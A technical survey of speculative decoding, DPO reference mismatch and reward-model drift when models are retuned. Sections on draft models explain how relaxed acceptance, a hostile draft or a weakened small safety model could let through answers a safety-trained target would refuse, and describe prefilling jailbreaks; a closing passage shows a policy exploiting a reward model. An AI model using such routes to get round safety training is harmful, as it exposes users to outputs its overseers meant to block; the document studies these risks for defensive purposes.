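Comparing acceptance rates before and after tuning requires identical prompts, because a change in traffic can also lower the rate. In *EAGLE3 acceptance rate varies significantly across prompt distributions*, a discussion on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, matoujin described running GLM-5.1 with a ready-made draft model. The acceptance rate was often above 20% on coding prompts, but on real business requests the same, unchanged target accepted 5 of 624 drafted tokens, or 0.8%. Another user attributed this to a mismatch between the draft model's training data and matoujin's traffic, and recommended training the draft model on answers GLM-5.1 generated to matoujin's own prompts. After doing this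 with Chinese business data, that user had reached an average accepted length of 2.7 to 3.0 with four drafted tokens.

Longer answers may be another cause. Preference tuning often makes responses longer, and some researchers have reported that trained drafts do worse late in a long text, which they attribute to training on shorter texts. *Speculative Acceptance Does Not Decay with Position* (2026) found no such decline when independent small models were used as drafts on long chains of reasoning. A trained draft might therefore have fewer tokens accepted after an update only because the new answers are longer than the texts it was trained on, in which case retraining it on short examples wouldn't help.

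### When the target changes at every update

In reinforcement learning, every update can move the target model a little further from the draft model. Developers still want speculative decoding because generating the answers that the model learns from takes most of the training time. Hu and colleagues put generation at about 85% of each training step for reasoning models, and in one ByteDance run that they cite, 385 steps took 11 days on 128 GPUs. Speculative decoding has less time to save in conventional RLHF, where answers are often less than a tenth as long as reasoning answers.

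Hu and colleagues built TLT, a system that keeps refitting the draft during the run. A few very long answers usually hold up each step and leave other GPUs idle, so TLT uses those GPUs to train the draft. It also saves long answers from the previous step, because otherwise the draft would train mostly on the short answers that finish early. The draft's accuracy dipped each time the target changed and recovered within a few rounds of training. Without refitting, the draft predicted tokens several places ahead especially poorly. Refitting once every ten steps was enough, which suggests that each update changed the target only slightly.

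In *Intern-S2-Preview*, Shanghai AI Laboratory refits the draft model at every training step. The training objective first reduces KL divergence, which gives a poorly matched draft a strong signal to learn from. As acceptance improves, the objective shifts towards total variation distance, which corresponds exactly to the acceptance rate. The laboratory reports that acceptance kept rising during training and warns that a fixed draft would have become steadily worse.

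Iso and colleagues, working with NVIDIA's training software, found much less deterioration than this warning implies. Before training the target, they fitted an EAGLE-3 draft model to the target's own answers to the training problems, then froze the draft. In a run that started from the base version of Qwen3-8B, the target's accuracy on a competition maths test rose from about 3% to about 33%, and its answers became much longer. The frozen draft still remained useful throughout. Generation with it averaged 1.77 times normal speed, compared with 1.78 times when the draft was continually refitted.

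The draft's original training data mattered more. A frozen draft trained on general chat reached only 1.51 times normal speed in the same run, and refitting raised this to 1.63. In a second run, which started from a model that could already reason, the chat draft reached 1.19 times normal speed and the maths draft 1.53. Iso and colleagues conclude that refitting during training protects against a mismatch but is not a general way to gain speed.

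Their result fits the finding by Shenfeld and colleagues. It is also somewhat reassuring about preference tuning by reinforcement learning, if the draft model suits the kind of text the target model will write and a reward for style doesn't change far more tokens than a maths reward does.

Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Online Draft Co-Training for Speculative Decoding*, extended continual refitting to targets of up to 122 billion parameters. They trained the draft alongside the target, reusing internal states the software had already computed. This training added 6 to 20% to the time for each model update in the runs they timed. They compared their method with runs that had no draft, so their speedups combine the benefits of speculative decoding and refitting. A frozen draft might have achieved much of the same gain.

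*ReSpec* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also refits the draft model during training but gives more weight to answers that earned a high reward. It switches speculative decoding off when it would slow the server down.

| Study | Draft during training | Speedup in generation | Speedup in training overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | Refitted on idle GPUs | not listed | 1.7–2.1× |
| *Intern-S2-Preview* | Refitted at every step | about 2× | about 1.7× |
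| Iso and colleagues | Frozen after fitting to the task | 1.5–1.8× | 1.35–1.41× |
| Wang and colleagues | Refitted at every step | 1.48–2.25× | 1.19–1.88× |
| Chen and colleagues | Refitted, weighted by reward | not listed | about 1.84× on average, at most 4.53× |

These figures can't be used to rank the methods, because the models, hardware and baselines differ. The overall gain is always smaller than the gain in generation, since a draft can't speed up the rest of the training step.

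### Can an outdated draft disrupt training?

Chen and colleagues also reported that Qwen2.5 models often got worse when trained with a standard EAGLE-3 draft, a more serious problem than lost time. In one case, the validation score dropped to 0.15 after step 400. With ReSpec, scores stayed close to those of a run without a draft. The researchers list the outdated draft as one of three causes, along with unpredictable variation in the checking process and constant updates that amplify it.

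A drop that large suggests that the implementation wasn't exact. Under exact checking, even a useless draft leaves the target's distribution unchanged, so the model should learn from the same kind of answers as before. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026) describes one way this can happen. The programs that generate answers and the programs that train the model may batch and round their calculations differently, so they assign slightly different probabilities to the same token, and the differences accumulate over long answers. Speculative decoding changes how the generating program batches its work, so it could plausibly increase these differences.

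Other teams didn't see the problem. Hu, Iso, Wang and their colleagues each compared training with and without speculative decoding, and the reward or accuracy curves were nearly identical. Iso's team used a frozen draft model, so their result counts against the idea that an outdated draft is harmful in itself. The problem Chen and colleagues observed looks more like a fault in a particular setup than a general risk, though a run without the draft is still a useful check if scores fall after adding one.

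### Acceptance over the course of training

Gholipour and colleagues reviewed 80 methods for making this kind of training more efficient. They expect acceptance to fall when the target changes quickly, as it does early in training or after large updates. They also complain that researchers report acceptance only as a single average and that "no method reports acceptance against training progress".

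That claim is too strong. Wang and colleagues, whose system the survey covers, plot accepted length over whole training runs, and on a set of simulated office tasks it rises as training continues. Hu and colleagues plot the accuracy of the draft's predictions, which is closely related to acceptance, and their plot includes the dip after each update.

The complaint does hold for drafts that nobody refits. Wang and Hu's curves are for drafts that are continually trained, while Iso and colleagues plot generation time for their frozen draft, which reflects acceptance only indirectly. For a company that wants to preference-tune a model already in service and keep its draft, the most useful plot would show a frozen draft's acceptance rate against the target's KL divergence from its starting point. Training steps would be a less useful axis, because the same number of steps can move one model much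 further than another.

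## Can a draft model with different safety training change the answers?

If a company safety-trains its target model but keeps the old draft model, the draft still proposes answers the target should now refuse. The draft may also come from another developer and have had little safety training. If the software checks the draft's proposals exactly as described in the previous section, the mismatch slows generation but doesn't make harmful answers more likely. In practice, the check is sometimes only approximate, and some systems relax it deliberately.

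### Why the exact check protects the answer

Let p and q again be the target's and draft's probabilities for the next token. Accepted draft tokens contribute min(p(x), q(x)) to the probability of producing a token x, and replacements for rejected tokens contribute the rest, so the total is p(x) whatever the draft is. This holds after any preceding text, because the software discards everything that follows a rejected token. The probability of a complete response is the product of these token probabilities, so it is also the same as under the target alone. The chance of a harmful response is the sum of the probabilities of all harmful responses, so it doesn't depend on the draft either.

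In the Linux example, a draft from before the safety training proposes "Use" 70% of the time, while the retrained target gives it only 20%. The software accepts it with probability 0.20/0.70, so exactly 20% of replies open with "Use". The software replaces every rejected "Use" with "I", and 70% of replies open with "I", the same share as the target alone would produce.

### Relaxing the check to save time

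Some systems accept more drafted tokens than the exact rule allows. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SPEC-RL*, did this to speed up reinforcement learning. Their method has no draft model. It reuses the answer that the policy gave to the same problem on its previous pass through the training data. The current policy checks this old answer, keeps everything before the first rejected token and writes the rest itself. An old token passes the check with probability

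$$\min\left(1,\;\ell\,\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\right)$$

where q now belongs to the earlier policy and ℓ is a setting called lenience. Raising ℓ above 1 lets the software reuse more of the old text.

Liu and colleagues describe ℓ = 1 as exactly consistent with the current policy, but their algorithm differs from the exact one in what it does after a rejection. It draws the next token from p instead of from the excess max(0, p − q), so it can pick the rejected token again. At that position, the probability of x is

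$$\min(q(x),\ell p(x))+(1-A)\,p(x),\qquad A=\sum_x\min(q(x),\ell p(x))$$

where A is the share of old tokens accepted. The table applies this formula to the first token of the Linux example, with the model from before the safety training as the earlier policy.

| Rule | Old tokens accepted | Replies that open with "I" |
|---|---|---|
| Exact check | 35% | 70% |
| SPEC-RL, ℓ = 1 | 35% | 51% |
| SPEC-RL, ℓ = 1.5 | 50% | 40% |
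| SPEC-RL, ℓ = 2 | 65% | 30% |
| SPEC-RL, ℓ = 3.5 or more | 100% | 5% |

At the highest setting, the software reuses every old token, and the safety training has no effect on how the reply begins. Consecutive policies in a real training run are much more alike than these two. At ℓ = 1, the error in any token's probability can't exceed the share of tokens rejected, so the error is small when the policies nearly agree.

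Across nine combinations of model and training algorithm in Liu and colleagues' experiments, SPEC-RL generated answers 2.31 times as fast on average, and average accuracy hardly changed. The tests covered mathematics, scientific knowledge and following instructions, but not refusals. In a safety-training run, lenience could slow learning by letting SPEC-RL reuse harmful answers that the current policy has become less likely to produce.

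Relaxed acceptance can also affect users directly. Suppose a server runs at a temperature of 0 and accepts any drafted token that is among the target's ten most likely and no more than 0.6 below the top probability. The target gives "I" a probability of 0.70, so on its own it would always open with that word. The old draft proposes "Use", which the target gives 0.20, and the server accepts it. The user may then get an answer to a request that the target alone would always have refused. Modular's *SpeculativeConfig* has a relaxed-acceptance option, off by default, for the reasoning a model writes before its answer. Its default thresholds of 10 and 0.6 seem to work in a similar way.

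### Rounding and programming errors

Computers round numbers, so adding the same values in a different order can give slightly different totals. Speculative decoding checks several tokens in one pass, which changes the order of the calculations. At a temperature of 0, a tiny difference can decide between two nearly tied tokens, and that choice affects the rest of the answer. According to vLLM's documentation, speculative decoding is therefore exact only up to the precision of the hardware, and the number of requests processed together can also change the output.

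Rounding can turn an individual refusal into an answer or the reverse, but there is no reason to expect it to favour the draft's preferences. Programming errors can do more harm. When a server handles several requests at once, the target may accept five drafted tokens for one request and only one for another, and the software has to realign texts of different lengths. *Batch Speculative Decoding Done Right* (2025) tested two public programs that do this, and both produced corrupted output. Hugging Face's widely used implementation kept the guarantee, but only for one request at a time.

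Other bugs affect only speed. bedeks (2026), in *[Bugfix][Spec Decode] Wire draft_probs into probabilistic draft_model rejection*, found that vLLM wasn't passing the draft's probabilities to the part of the program that checks tokens. The program fell back on a rule for drafts that come without probabilities. A standard rule of this kind accepts a drafted token x with probability p(x), and otherwise picks a different token in proportion to the target's probabilities. Any other token y then appears with probability

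$$(1-p(x))\cdot\frac{p(y)}{1-p(x)}=p(y)$$

The output is still exact, but the acceptance rate falls from the sum of min(p, q) to the sum of p times q. In bedeks's tests, the fix raised acceptance from about 22% to 45%.

### A draft trained to prefer harmful answers

Kadadekar (2026), in *Speculative Decoding at Temperature Zero*, tested whether a draft model's safety training affects the output of a real serving program. Kadadekar ran each prompt through the target model alone and then with a draft model, both at temperature 0, and compared the answers.

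The core experiment used three pairs of small Llama and Qwen models, with targets of up to about 3 billion parameters. Of the 953 prompts, 468 tested safety using harmful requests, jailbreaks (prompts meant to bypass safety training), and questions about social bias and common falsehoods. The rest tested knowledge and reasoning. The experiment produced 16,783 outputs, of which 4,765 came from models running alone, 5,718 from speculative decoding under two acceptance settings, and 6,300 from runs that varied the number of drafted tokens.

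Kadadekar judged the results with a procedure called the Typical-Acceptance Invariance Screen, or TAIS, which has three criteria:

1. On each test, the effect size must be below 0.1. The measure is Cohen's h, the absolute difference between 2 arcsin √p for the two systems, where p is the share of answers that pass.
2. A statistical equivalence test must show that the two shares differ by less than 3 percentage points.
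3. The software compares the answers byte for byte. If at least 99.5% are identical, the system gets a "strong" flag. If fewer are, it gets a "moderate" flag as long as it meets the other two criteria.

In the core experiment, 2,592 of 2,859 answers (90.66%) were byte-identical to the target model's. Kadadekar attributes the 267 differences to rounding. Ten of them changed a safety score, or 0.7% of the 1,404 comparisons on safety prompts. The equivalence test passed in 25 of 27 cases. In the other two, both systems scored 100% on a knowledge or reasoning test, and the formula doesn't work when no answer is wrong.

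Kadadekar then trained a hostile draft model with DPO on 12,800 human comparisons about harmlessness, reversing the labels so the model learned to prefer the answers people had rejected. The target was the unmodified 3-billion-parameter Llama model. The table shows how often each system refused requests from AdvBench, a standard set of harmful prompts.

| Draft | Refusals by the draft alone | Refusals by the target with this draft |
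|---|---|---|
| Original | 93% | 79% |
| Trained on reversed preferences | 2% | 79% |

The target alone also refused 79%. All 4,006 outputs with the hostile draft were byte-identical to those with the original draft, as were all the outputs with a compressed version of the original. Changing the draft therefore had less effect than turning on speculative decoding. This is probably because the target did its calculations the same way whichever draft it was checking, so the rounding was the same.

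The largest effect on refusals in any matched comparison was 0.024, and it came from a change in number format, not from a draft model. When Kadadekar reran the core pairs in a less precise format, one target's refusal rate went from 79% to 78%. Only 36 to 53% of outputs stayed identical after that change, although the paper's abstract gives those figures as the share that changed. On other safety tests, the effect of the new format reached 0.054.

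### How much the experiment can show

The hostile-draft result is good evidence that this version of vLLM carried out the check correctly. At a temperature of 0, the exact rule accepts a drafted token only if it is the target model's most likely token, so in theory the answers should be identical apart from rounding. Kadadekar therefore presents the result as a test of the software, not a discovery. Kadadekar logged acceptance rates but doesn't report them for this comparison. Rates for the two drafts would have made the result more convincing by confirming that the hostile draft proposed different tokens.

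The statistical evidence is weaker than the sample counts suggest. Further experiments added 48,072 outputs, but half of these came from rerunning the core pairs with two random seeds. A seed has almost no effect at a temperature of 0, and the two sets of answers were identical. All the experiments used the same 953 prompts.

Kadadekar estimates that the smallest difference the core experiment could reliably detect was 7.4 to 8.3 points per model pair, or about 4.3 points when pooling several runs. Both figures are larger than the 3-point equivalence margin. In the rerun with the less precise format, one model's score on the jailbreak prompts rose from 40.8% to 43.5%, which Kadadekar lists as a pass. A 2.7-point difference would pass an ordinary equivalence test at the 5% level only if the standard error were below about 0.18 points. It would be about 0.26 even if all 4,006 outputs for that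 model pair had come from this one test and every change had gone in the same direction. The reported passes may therefore mean only that the observed difference was below 3 points, and the counts of changed answers are more reliable evidence.

Kadadekar also chose the effect-size cutoff of 0.1 after seeing the data, at about four times the largest effect on refusals. A check on seven held-out comparisons did little to test this choice, since the effect was exactly zero in all seven. Kadadekar acknowledges that this is circular and recommends a cutoff of 0.2 until independent data exist, though the results would pass with either cutoff.

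Every run used vLLM and a temperature of 0. Many chat services sample at higher temperatures, where two runs of the same model give different answers, so testing for a leak would require comparing refusal rates over many samples instead of comparing outputs byte by byte. Kadadekar didn't test tree-based drafting methods such as EAGLE. A 70-billion-parameter target with a draft refused 84% of harmful requests, but without a run of that target alone, we can't tell whether the draft made a difference.

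The experiment may not have tested relaxed acceptance either. Kadadekar calls one of its two settings typical acceptance, but its name in vLLM is "probabilistic", and according to bedeks it is meant to apply the ordinary rule based on p/q.

Kadadekar suggests that operators could skip a separate safety check when they add speculative decoding at a temperature of 0. This is reasonable for a configuration that has already passed a comparison like this one, but a new version of the serving software could introduce a bug.

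### When the small model is supposed to change the answer

Kadadekar looked for other studies that had measured safety with and without speculative decoding, and found only one. *Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding* (Wang, Zhu and Cheng, 2025) uses a small model to change a larger model's answers on purpose, to protect the larger model against attacks such as prefilling. In a prefilling attack, the attacker writes the first words of a compliant answer and the model continues from there. Safety-training a small model to recover from such an opening takes much less compute than retraining the large one.

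The small model drafts tokens, and the software checks them against a mixture of both models' probabilities instead of against the large model's alone. For a candidate token x, the mixture starts from the score

$$F(x)=P_{\text{large}}(x)+\alpha\,\bigl(P_{\text{small}}(x)-P_{\text{large}}(x)\bigr)$$

where α sets how much influence the small model has. No single α worked well in a test with a 1.1-billion-parameter small model and the 13-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2. High values reduced accuracy on school-level maths, while low values gave too little protection.

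Wang, Zhu and Cheng therefore made the method switch between two modes. For every few tokens, the software calculates a match ratio, the share of them that the small model drafted and the mixture accepted. On ordinary questions, the two models mostly agree, so the ratio stays high and the software chooses mainly from tokens that both models rank highly. It relies on the large model if that model's top choices are missing from this set. On a jailbreak, the large model tends to comply while the small one refuses, so the ratio falls. The software then also considers tokens that only the small model ranks highly, which makes a refusal possible even if the large model gives it a very low probability.

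Kadadekar calculated effect sizes (Cohen's h) of 0.53 to 1.30 from the published results, far above any in the exact-check experiments. The two sets of results aren't directly comparable, because this method was designed to change safety behaviour, but the larger values show that Cohen's h rises when a small model has real influence.

This design makes the system sensitive to retraining either model. If the developer preference-tunes the large model and its style changes, the two models may disagree more on harmless questions. The software could misclassify this disagreement as an attack and give the weaker model more influence, leading to worse answers or unnecessary refusals. If safety training teaches the large model to refuse requests that the small model still answers, the mixture would be more likely to answer them than the large model alone would be, because the method assumes that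 the small model is the safer of the two.

Retraining the small model could be more dangerous. Suppose a jailbreak leads the large model to give "Sure" a probability of 0.9 and "I" 0.1, while the small model gives "Sure" 0.1 and "I" 0.9. With α = 0.8, the mixture gives "I" 0.74. If later fine-tuning weakens the small model's safety training until it matches the large one, "I" falls to 0.1. Because the models now agree, the match ratio stays high and the software doesn't switch modes. It would also accept more drafted tokens and run faster, so an operator who monitored only speed and acceptance would see an improvement while the protection disappeared. These failures follow from how the method works, and testing them would require retraining one model while keeping the other fixed.

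## What goes wrong when the reference model no longer fits?

Unlike a mismatched draft model, a mismatched reference model causes problems during training, so the trained model learns less from the new data than it should.

RLHF uses a KL penalty to keep the policy close to the reference model, and DPO uses the reference model as a baseline. The DPO loss compares how strongly the policy favours the preferred answer over the rejected one with how strongly the reference model does.

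### From the reward formula to the DPO loss

Taking logarithms of the exponential-tilting formula for the ideal tuned model and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the two models:

$$r(y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}+\beta\log Z$$

*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) sets out the remaining steps. DPO assumes that people prefer answer y_w to answer y_l with probability σ(r(y_w) − r(y_l)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability. Z depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when the rewards are subtracted.

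The result is easier to read with two definitions. The policy margin, Δ_θ, is the log-probability of the preferred answer minus that of the rejected one under the model in training. The reference margin, Δ_ref, is the same difference under the reference model. The reward difference is then β(Δ_θ − Δ_ref), and DPO minimises

$$L=-\log\sigma\bigl(\beta(\Delta_\theta-\Delta_{\text{ref}})\bigr)$$

Differentiating with respect to the policy margin gives

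$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial\Delta_\theta}=-\beta\,\underbrace{\sigma\bigl(-\beta(\Delta_\theta-\Delta_{\text{ref}})\bigr)}_{\text{weight}}$$

Each update raises the policy margin, and the weight controls the strength of each update on a scale from 0 to 1. Training usually starts with the policy and the reference identical, so every pair starts with a weight of 0.5. The weight falls as the policy margin rises above the reference margin, even if the policy still favours the wrong answer.

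### How an earlier round of tuning spoils the baseline

Suppose a developer tunes a model to write long, detailed answers, then collects new comparisons in which people prefer short ones. For one prompt, the original model gave a short and a long answer equal probability. The long answer's reward in the first round was 2 points higher, and β was 0.1. In the ideal case, tuning makes the long answer's log-probability 2/0.1 = 20 higher than the short one's, so the tuned model has a margin of −20 on the new pair, where the short answer is preferred. The developer then uses this model as both the starting policy and the reference for the second round.

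Partway through training, the policy margin has risen to −5. The model still gives the long answer about 150 times the probability of the short one, but the pair's weight is only σ(−0.1 × 15) = 0.18. A loss with no reference would give the pair a weight of σ(0.5) = 0.62.

| Reference margin | Weight at policy margin −20 | At −5 | At 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −20 (model from the first round) | 0.50 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
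| 0 (original model, or no reference) | 0.88 | 0.62 | 0.50 |

Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-Based Preference Optimization*, call this premature satisfaction. Because the weight never reaches zero, enough training would still reverse the order, but real runs often last only one to three passes through the data.

This is a fault if the developer meant the new preference to replace the old one, because the result is a compromise between them. But the KL penalty is supposed to keep the policy near the reference, and the ideal final margin is −20 plus the new reward difference divided by β. The short answer therefore becomes the more likely one only if its new reward is more than 2 points higher, meaning people would choose it more than 88% of the time.

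Using the original model as the reference again restores the larger weights, but it can undo earlier training. Suppose the first round was safety training and the second uses RLHF with a reward that covers only writing style. Where the reward doesn't distinguish between two answers, the ideal policy keeps the ratio of their probabilities under the reference. In the Linux example, a penalty anchored to the original model would pull the chance of a reply opening with "I" from 70% back towards 5% on any such prompt in the training set. Anchoring to the safety-trained model would preserve the refusals, including the unnecessary ones. The same choice arises when the reference is a distilled copy of an older model.

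### How often references disagree with the data

Yuan and colleagues call a reference pessimistic on a pair if its margin is negative. They measured margins on UltraFeedback, a public set of about 61,000 comparisons, using three versions of Llama-3-8B as the reference: the base model, an instruction-trained model, and one further tuned with SimPO, a method that needs no reference. The stronger models were pessimistic less often, but even the SimPO model was pessimistic on about 45% of pairs.

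An earlier paper, *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Liu and Cohan, 2024), reported a similar result. An instruction-trained Mistral 7B gave the preferred answer the higher probability in only 43.5% of UltraFeedback validation pairs.

These shares probably overstate how often a reference is wrong about quality. A long answer usually has a lower total probability than a short one because its probability is the product of more token probabilities, so a negative margin may only mean that the preferred answer is longer. Yuan and colleagues didn't adjust for length when they measured margins. SimPO's training does, so it didn't directly improve the unadjusted margins they measured.

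Their remedy, HyPO, replaces the reference margin in the loss with max(0, Δ_ref). The DPO loss is unchanged for pairs where the reference model already gives the preferred answer the higher probability. For pessimistic pairs, the reference margin becomes zero, which raises the weight in the example from 0.18 to 0.62.

The cleanest test applied DPO and HyPO to the same instruction-trained Llama-3-8B, with the same reference model and settings. The tuned model favoured the preferred answer in 55.9% of held-out pairs with DPO and 60.4% with HyPO. An AI judge preferred HyPO's answers to DPO's 55.9% of the time (the matching figure is a coincidence). On AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4 compares a model's answers with its own and the score corrects for the judge's bias towards length, the win rate was 24.3% with DPO and 28.8% with HyPO.

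The improvement is real, but premature satisfaction may not explain all of it. This test used a β of 0.01, which would make the two weights in the example nearly equal, at 0.46 and 0.51. The effect becomes large only when margins reach the hundreds. Long answers can produce such margins, but they are also where length distorts the margin most.

Ordering more pairs correctly is also weak evidence that a model gives better answers. When Liu, Liu and Cohan removed the reference from the DPO loss, the tuned Mistral model ordered 69.7% of pairs correctly, compared with 60.5% for DPO. But it scored lower on AlpacaEval 2, at 12.84 against 16.25, and its answers were about twice as long.

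### Would a better reference solve the problem?

Yuan and colleagues argue that a better reference wouldn't solve the problem, because the loss stays the same and some pairs will always have negative margins. But a better reference still helped them a lot. Their headline result, an average relative improvement of 41.2% over DPO, comes from a version of HyPO that also uses a reference already tuned with SimPO and a fixed extra margin that the policy has to exceed. On Llama-3-8B, this full version reached 34.7% on AlpacaEval 2. It reached 29.3% without the better reference and 33.2% without the extra margin. The change to the loss accounts for 4.5 of the 10.4 points gained over DPO.

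Liu, Liu and Cohan found in 2024 that a stronger reference model helps only if it suits the model being trained. They tuned two models with about 7 billion parameters, the Mistral model and Tulu 2, which derives from Llama 2. For each, they tried the model itself, a stronger Mistral model and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 as the reference. The table shows the best AlpacaEval 2 score for each combination.

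| Model in training | Before DPO | Itself as reference | Stronger Mistral | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 7.57 | 16.25 | 20.25 | 15.37 |
| Tulu 2 7B | 8.50 | 10.46 | 7.85 | 11.17 |

Llama 3 was by far the strongest model on this benchmark, but the Mistral model did slightly worse with it as a reference than with no outside model. With the stronger Mistral as its reference, Tulu 2 fell below its starting score, and its output degenerated when β was 0.1 or less. Liu, Liu and Cohan suggest that a compatible reference needs a similar architecture or similar training data. This explanation is plausible, but it rests on four results from only two model families, with no independent measure of similarity.

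β also has to change with the reference. The best value was 0.01 or 0.02 when each model was its own reference and 1.0 with a suitable stronger one. A team that replaces its reference but keeps the old β could get a poor result and blame the wrong component.

One further experiment resembles the case of an earlier alignment round. It used the best DPO-tuned Mistral model as the reference and tuned the original instruction-trained model again. The best score was 16.75, barely above the reference's 16.24, and the other four values of β gave scores between 14.80 and 15.20.

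*Pre-DPO* (2025) reports better results from a similar idea. It tunes a model by an ordinary method, then uses the result as a "guiding" reference. The weight formula suggests why this might work if training starts again from the untuned model. When the first run has raised the margin on a pair, the reference margin is above the policy margin, so the pair starts with a weight above 0.5. Pairs that the first run failed to learn, which may include mislabelled ones, start lower. An aligned reference can therefore direct training towards useful examples, as long as the new data express the same preferences as the old. If people's preferences have changed, the pairs that reflect the change get the lowest weights.

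### Reference mismatch in image models

*Margin-aware Preference Optimization for Aligning Diffusion Models without Reference* (Hong, Paul and colleagues, 2024) describes a related problem in image generators, which it calls reference mismatch. The probability of a whole image is impractical to compute, so Diffusion-DPO, the image version of DPO, uses errors in the noise estimate instead. The policy does well on a pair if it has reduced its error relative to the reference more on the preferred image than on the rejected one.

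Hong and colleagues distinguish two kinds of mismatch. In a reference-chosen mismatch, the preferred images are unlike what the reference normally produces, so the reference margin is strongly negative. To create one, they used Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL) to generate 1,000 pairs, each with a preferred cartoon or pixel-art image and a rejected realistic one. In a reference-rejected mismatch, the rejected images are the unusual ones, so the margin is strongly positive. For this they paired ordinary pictures of women with sexual images, which the model had to learn to avoid.

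The MaPO method drops the reference model. It trains the model directly on the preferred images and adds a term that widens the gap between preferred and rejected ones. With GPT-4o as the judge, MaPO beat Diffusion-DPO in at least 73% of cartoon comparisons and nearly all pixel-art ones. On prompts designed to elicit unsafe images, GPT-4o rated MaPO safer than Diffusion-DPO 87% of the time.

The style result fits the account of pessimistic references, but the safety result is harder to explain that way. Hong and colleagues argue that a model that already favours the preferred images has little left to learn from Diffusion-DPO. In the DPO formula, however, a pair with a reference margin of +20 still starts with a weight of 0.5. A loss without a reference would give it only 0.12 at β = 0.1, so ordinary DPO should push harder on such pairs.

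Diffusion-DPO may have changed the model too little in a short run on 1,000 pairs. In *Linear-DPO*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out that Diffusion-DPO's β is often around 2,500, which is so large that developers have to use tiny learning rates to keep training stable. But Hong and colleagues tried values of β down to 50 on the cartoon data without success, and they acknowledge that the size or quality of the training set could be responsible.

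Later comparisons were less favourable to MaPO on general preference data, where the mismatch is mild. Kang, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Direct Preference Optimization in Diffusion Models*, compared each tuned version of SDXL with the original, using five automatic scoring models. On average, MaPO's images scored higher than the original's 60.2% of the time, while Diffusion-DPO's did so 65.1% of the time. MaPO did much better on aesthetics but much worse on matching images to their prompts. Li and colleagues also found that MaPO scored lower than Diffusion-DPO on three sets of prompts, using three scoring models.

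Human voters had instead favored MaPO in June 2024, ranking it 7th and Diffusion-DPO 20th of 25 models on a public leaderboard. Neither later team repeated the cartoon or safety experiments, so MaPO may still be the better choice when the preferred style is very different from anything the reference model normally produces.

### What each remedy gives up

Developers can refresh the reference during training (as TR-DPO does), drop it (as SimPO does), or correct the loss. Yuan and colleagues tested all three approaches on language models. The figures are length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2, in per cent. "Base" models had only the researchers' own instruction training before preference tuning, while "Instruct" models came ready-made from their developers.

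| Method | Mistral 7B Base | Mistral 7B Instruct | Llama-3-8B Base | Llama-3-8B Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, fixed reference | 22.6 | 35.1 | 24.3 | 40.9 |
| TR-DPO | 24.9 | 36.5 | 31.8 | 46.7 |
| SimPO | 27.3 | 38.4 | 30.7 | 46.0 |
| HyPO, full version | 32.8 | 38.9 | 34.7 | 49.5 |

HyPO leads in every column, but only with its better reference model and extra margin. With the corrected loss alone, it scores 28.8% on Llama-3-8B Base, below both TR-DPO and SimPO.

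Refreshing the reference works because it resets the weights. If the developer copies the policy into the reference when the margin in the example has reached −5, the pair's weight jumps from 0.18 back to 0.5. But each round then stays close only to the one before, so the total distance from the original model keeps growing. In the ideal case, ten rounds with the same reward, each starting from a fresh reference, end at the same distribution as a single round with β ten times smaller.

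When Kang and colleagues replaced an image model's reference every 32 training steps, the model lost its ability to produce plausible pictures. They then froze the reference once its estimated divergence from the original model passed a limit. With this limit, refreshing raised Stable Diffusion 1.5's average win rate over its untuned version from 69.4% to 76.8%. Cutting β from 5,000 to 1,000 with a fixed reference added only about 0.1 percentage points, so in practice refreshing did more than loosen the penalty.

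Li and colleagues update the reference at every step by moving it a small fraction of the way towards the policy. A fraction of 0.5% worked best, while 1% and 10% both gave worse results than keeping the reference fixed.

Dropping the reference also saves resources. MaPO took 14.5% less training time than Diffusion-DPO and used 17.5% less peak memory, not counting the model itself. But the developer then needs another way to keep the model stable. SimPO corrects for length, and MaPO keeps training on the preferred images. Liu, Liu and Cohan's version had no substitute for the reference, which probably explains its very long answers.

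HyPO adds almost no computing time and keeps the anchor on pairs where the reference agrees with the data, but it loses some protection against bad labels. If an annotator marked the wrong answer as preferred and the reference rightly disagrees, DPO soon reduces the weight on that pair, while HyPO keeps training the model towards the wrong answer. Other skills can also get worse. On GSM8K, a school maths test, Llama-3-8B Instruct scored 74.8% before tuning, 73.5% after DPO, 71.3% after SimPO and 70.3% after HyPO.

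### Successive rounds

Companies that keep updating a model face this choice at every round, but there is little evidence about repeated rounds. *TPMM-DPO* (2026), which proposes merging models across repeated rounds of DPO, warns that once the reference stops being a reliable anchor, updates may continue in a biased direction. None of the experiments above compares the possible references for a model that has already been aligned once and is then aligned again with conflicting preferences.

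A developer can at least check for the problem before the second round starts. DPO has to compute the reference's log-probabilities anyway, so finding the reference margins on the new data takes almost no extra compute. The developer can then multiply each margin by β. A result of −2 means that the pair's weight will have fallen to 0.12 by the time the policy is merely neutral between the two answers. If many pairs have values like this and the preferred answers aren't just longer, the new data conflict with what the earlier round taught the model, and the developer has to decide which should prevail.

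## When do reward models and guided decoding stop working after an update?

A scoring model can depend on the policy through its training data or through what it predicts. A reward model scores finished responses, and its training data usually come from an earlier policy. A policy update doesn't change people's opinion of a given response, so a perfect reward model would stay accurate, but a real one is reliable only on responses like those in its training data. A value function scores an unfinished response by predicting the reward it will earn if a particular policy writes the rest, so even a perfect value function becomes wrong when a different policy takes over. *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (2026) notes that every update in reinforcement learning changes both the texts a policy produces and the true value function.

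### Why more data may not keep a reward model accurate

Covariate shift occurs when the inputs to a model change but the right answer for each input stays the same. Suppose readers like summaries best at 150 words, and a reward model's score can only be a straight-line function of length. The starting policy almost always writes between 50 and 150 words. Longer is better in that range, so the line slopes upwards, and a million more comparisons from the same policy would only measure the slope more precisely. Reinforcement learning then pushes the policy to 250 words, where each extra word makes the summary worse but still raises its score.

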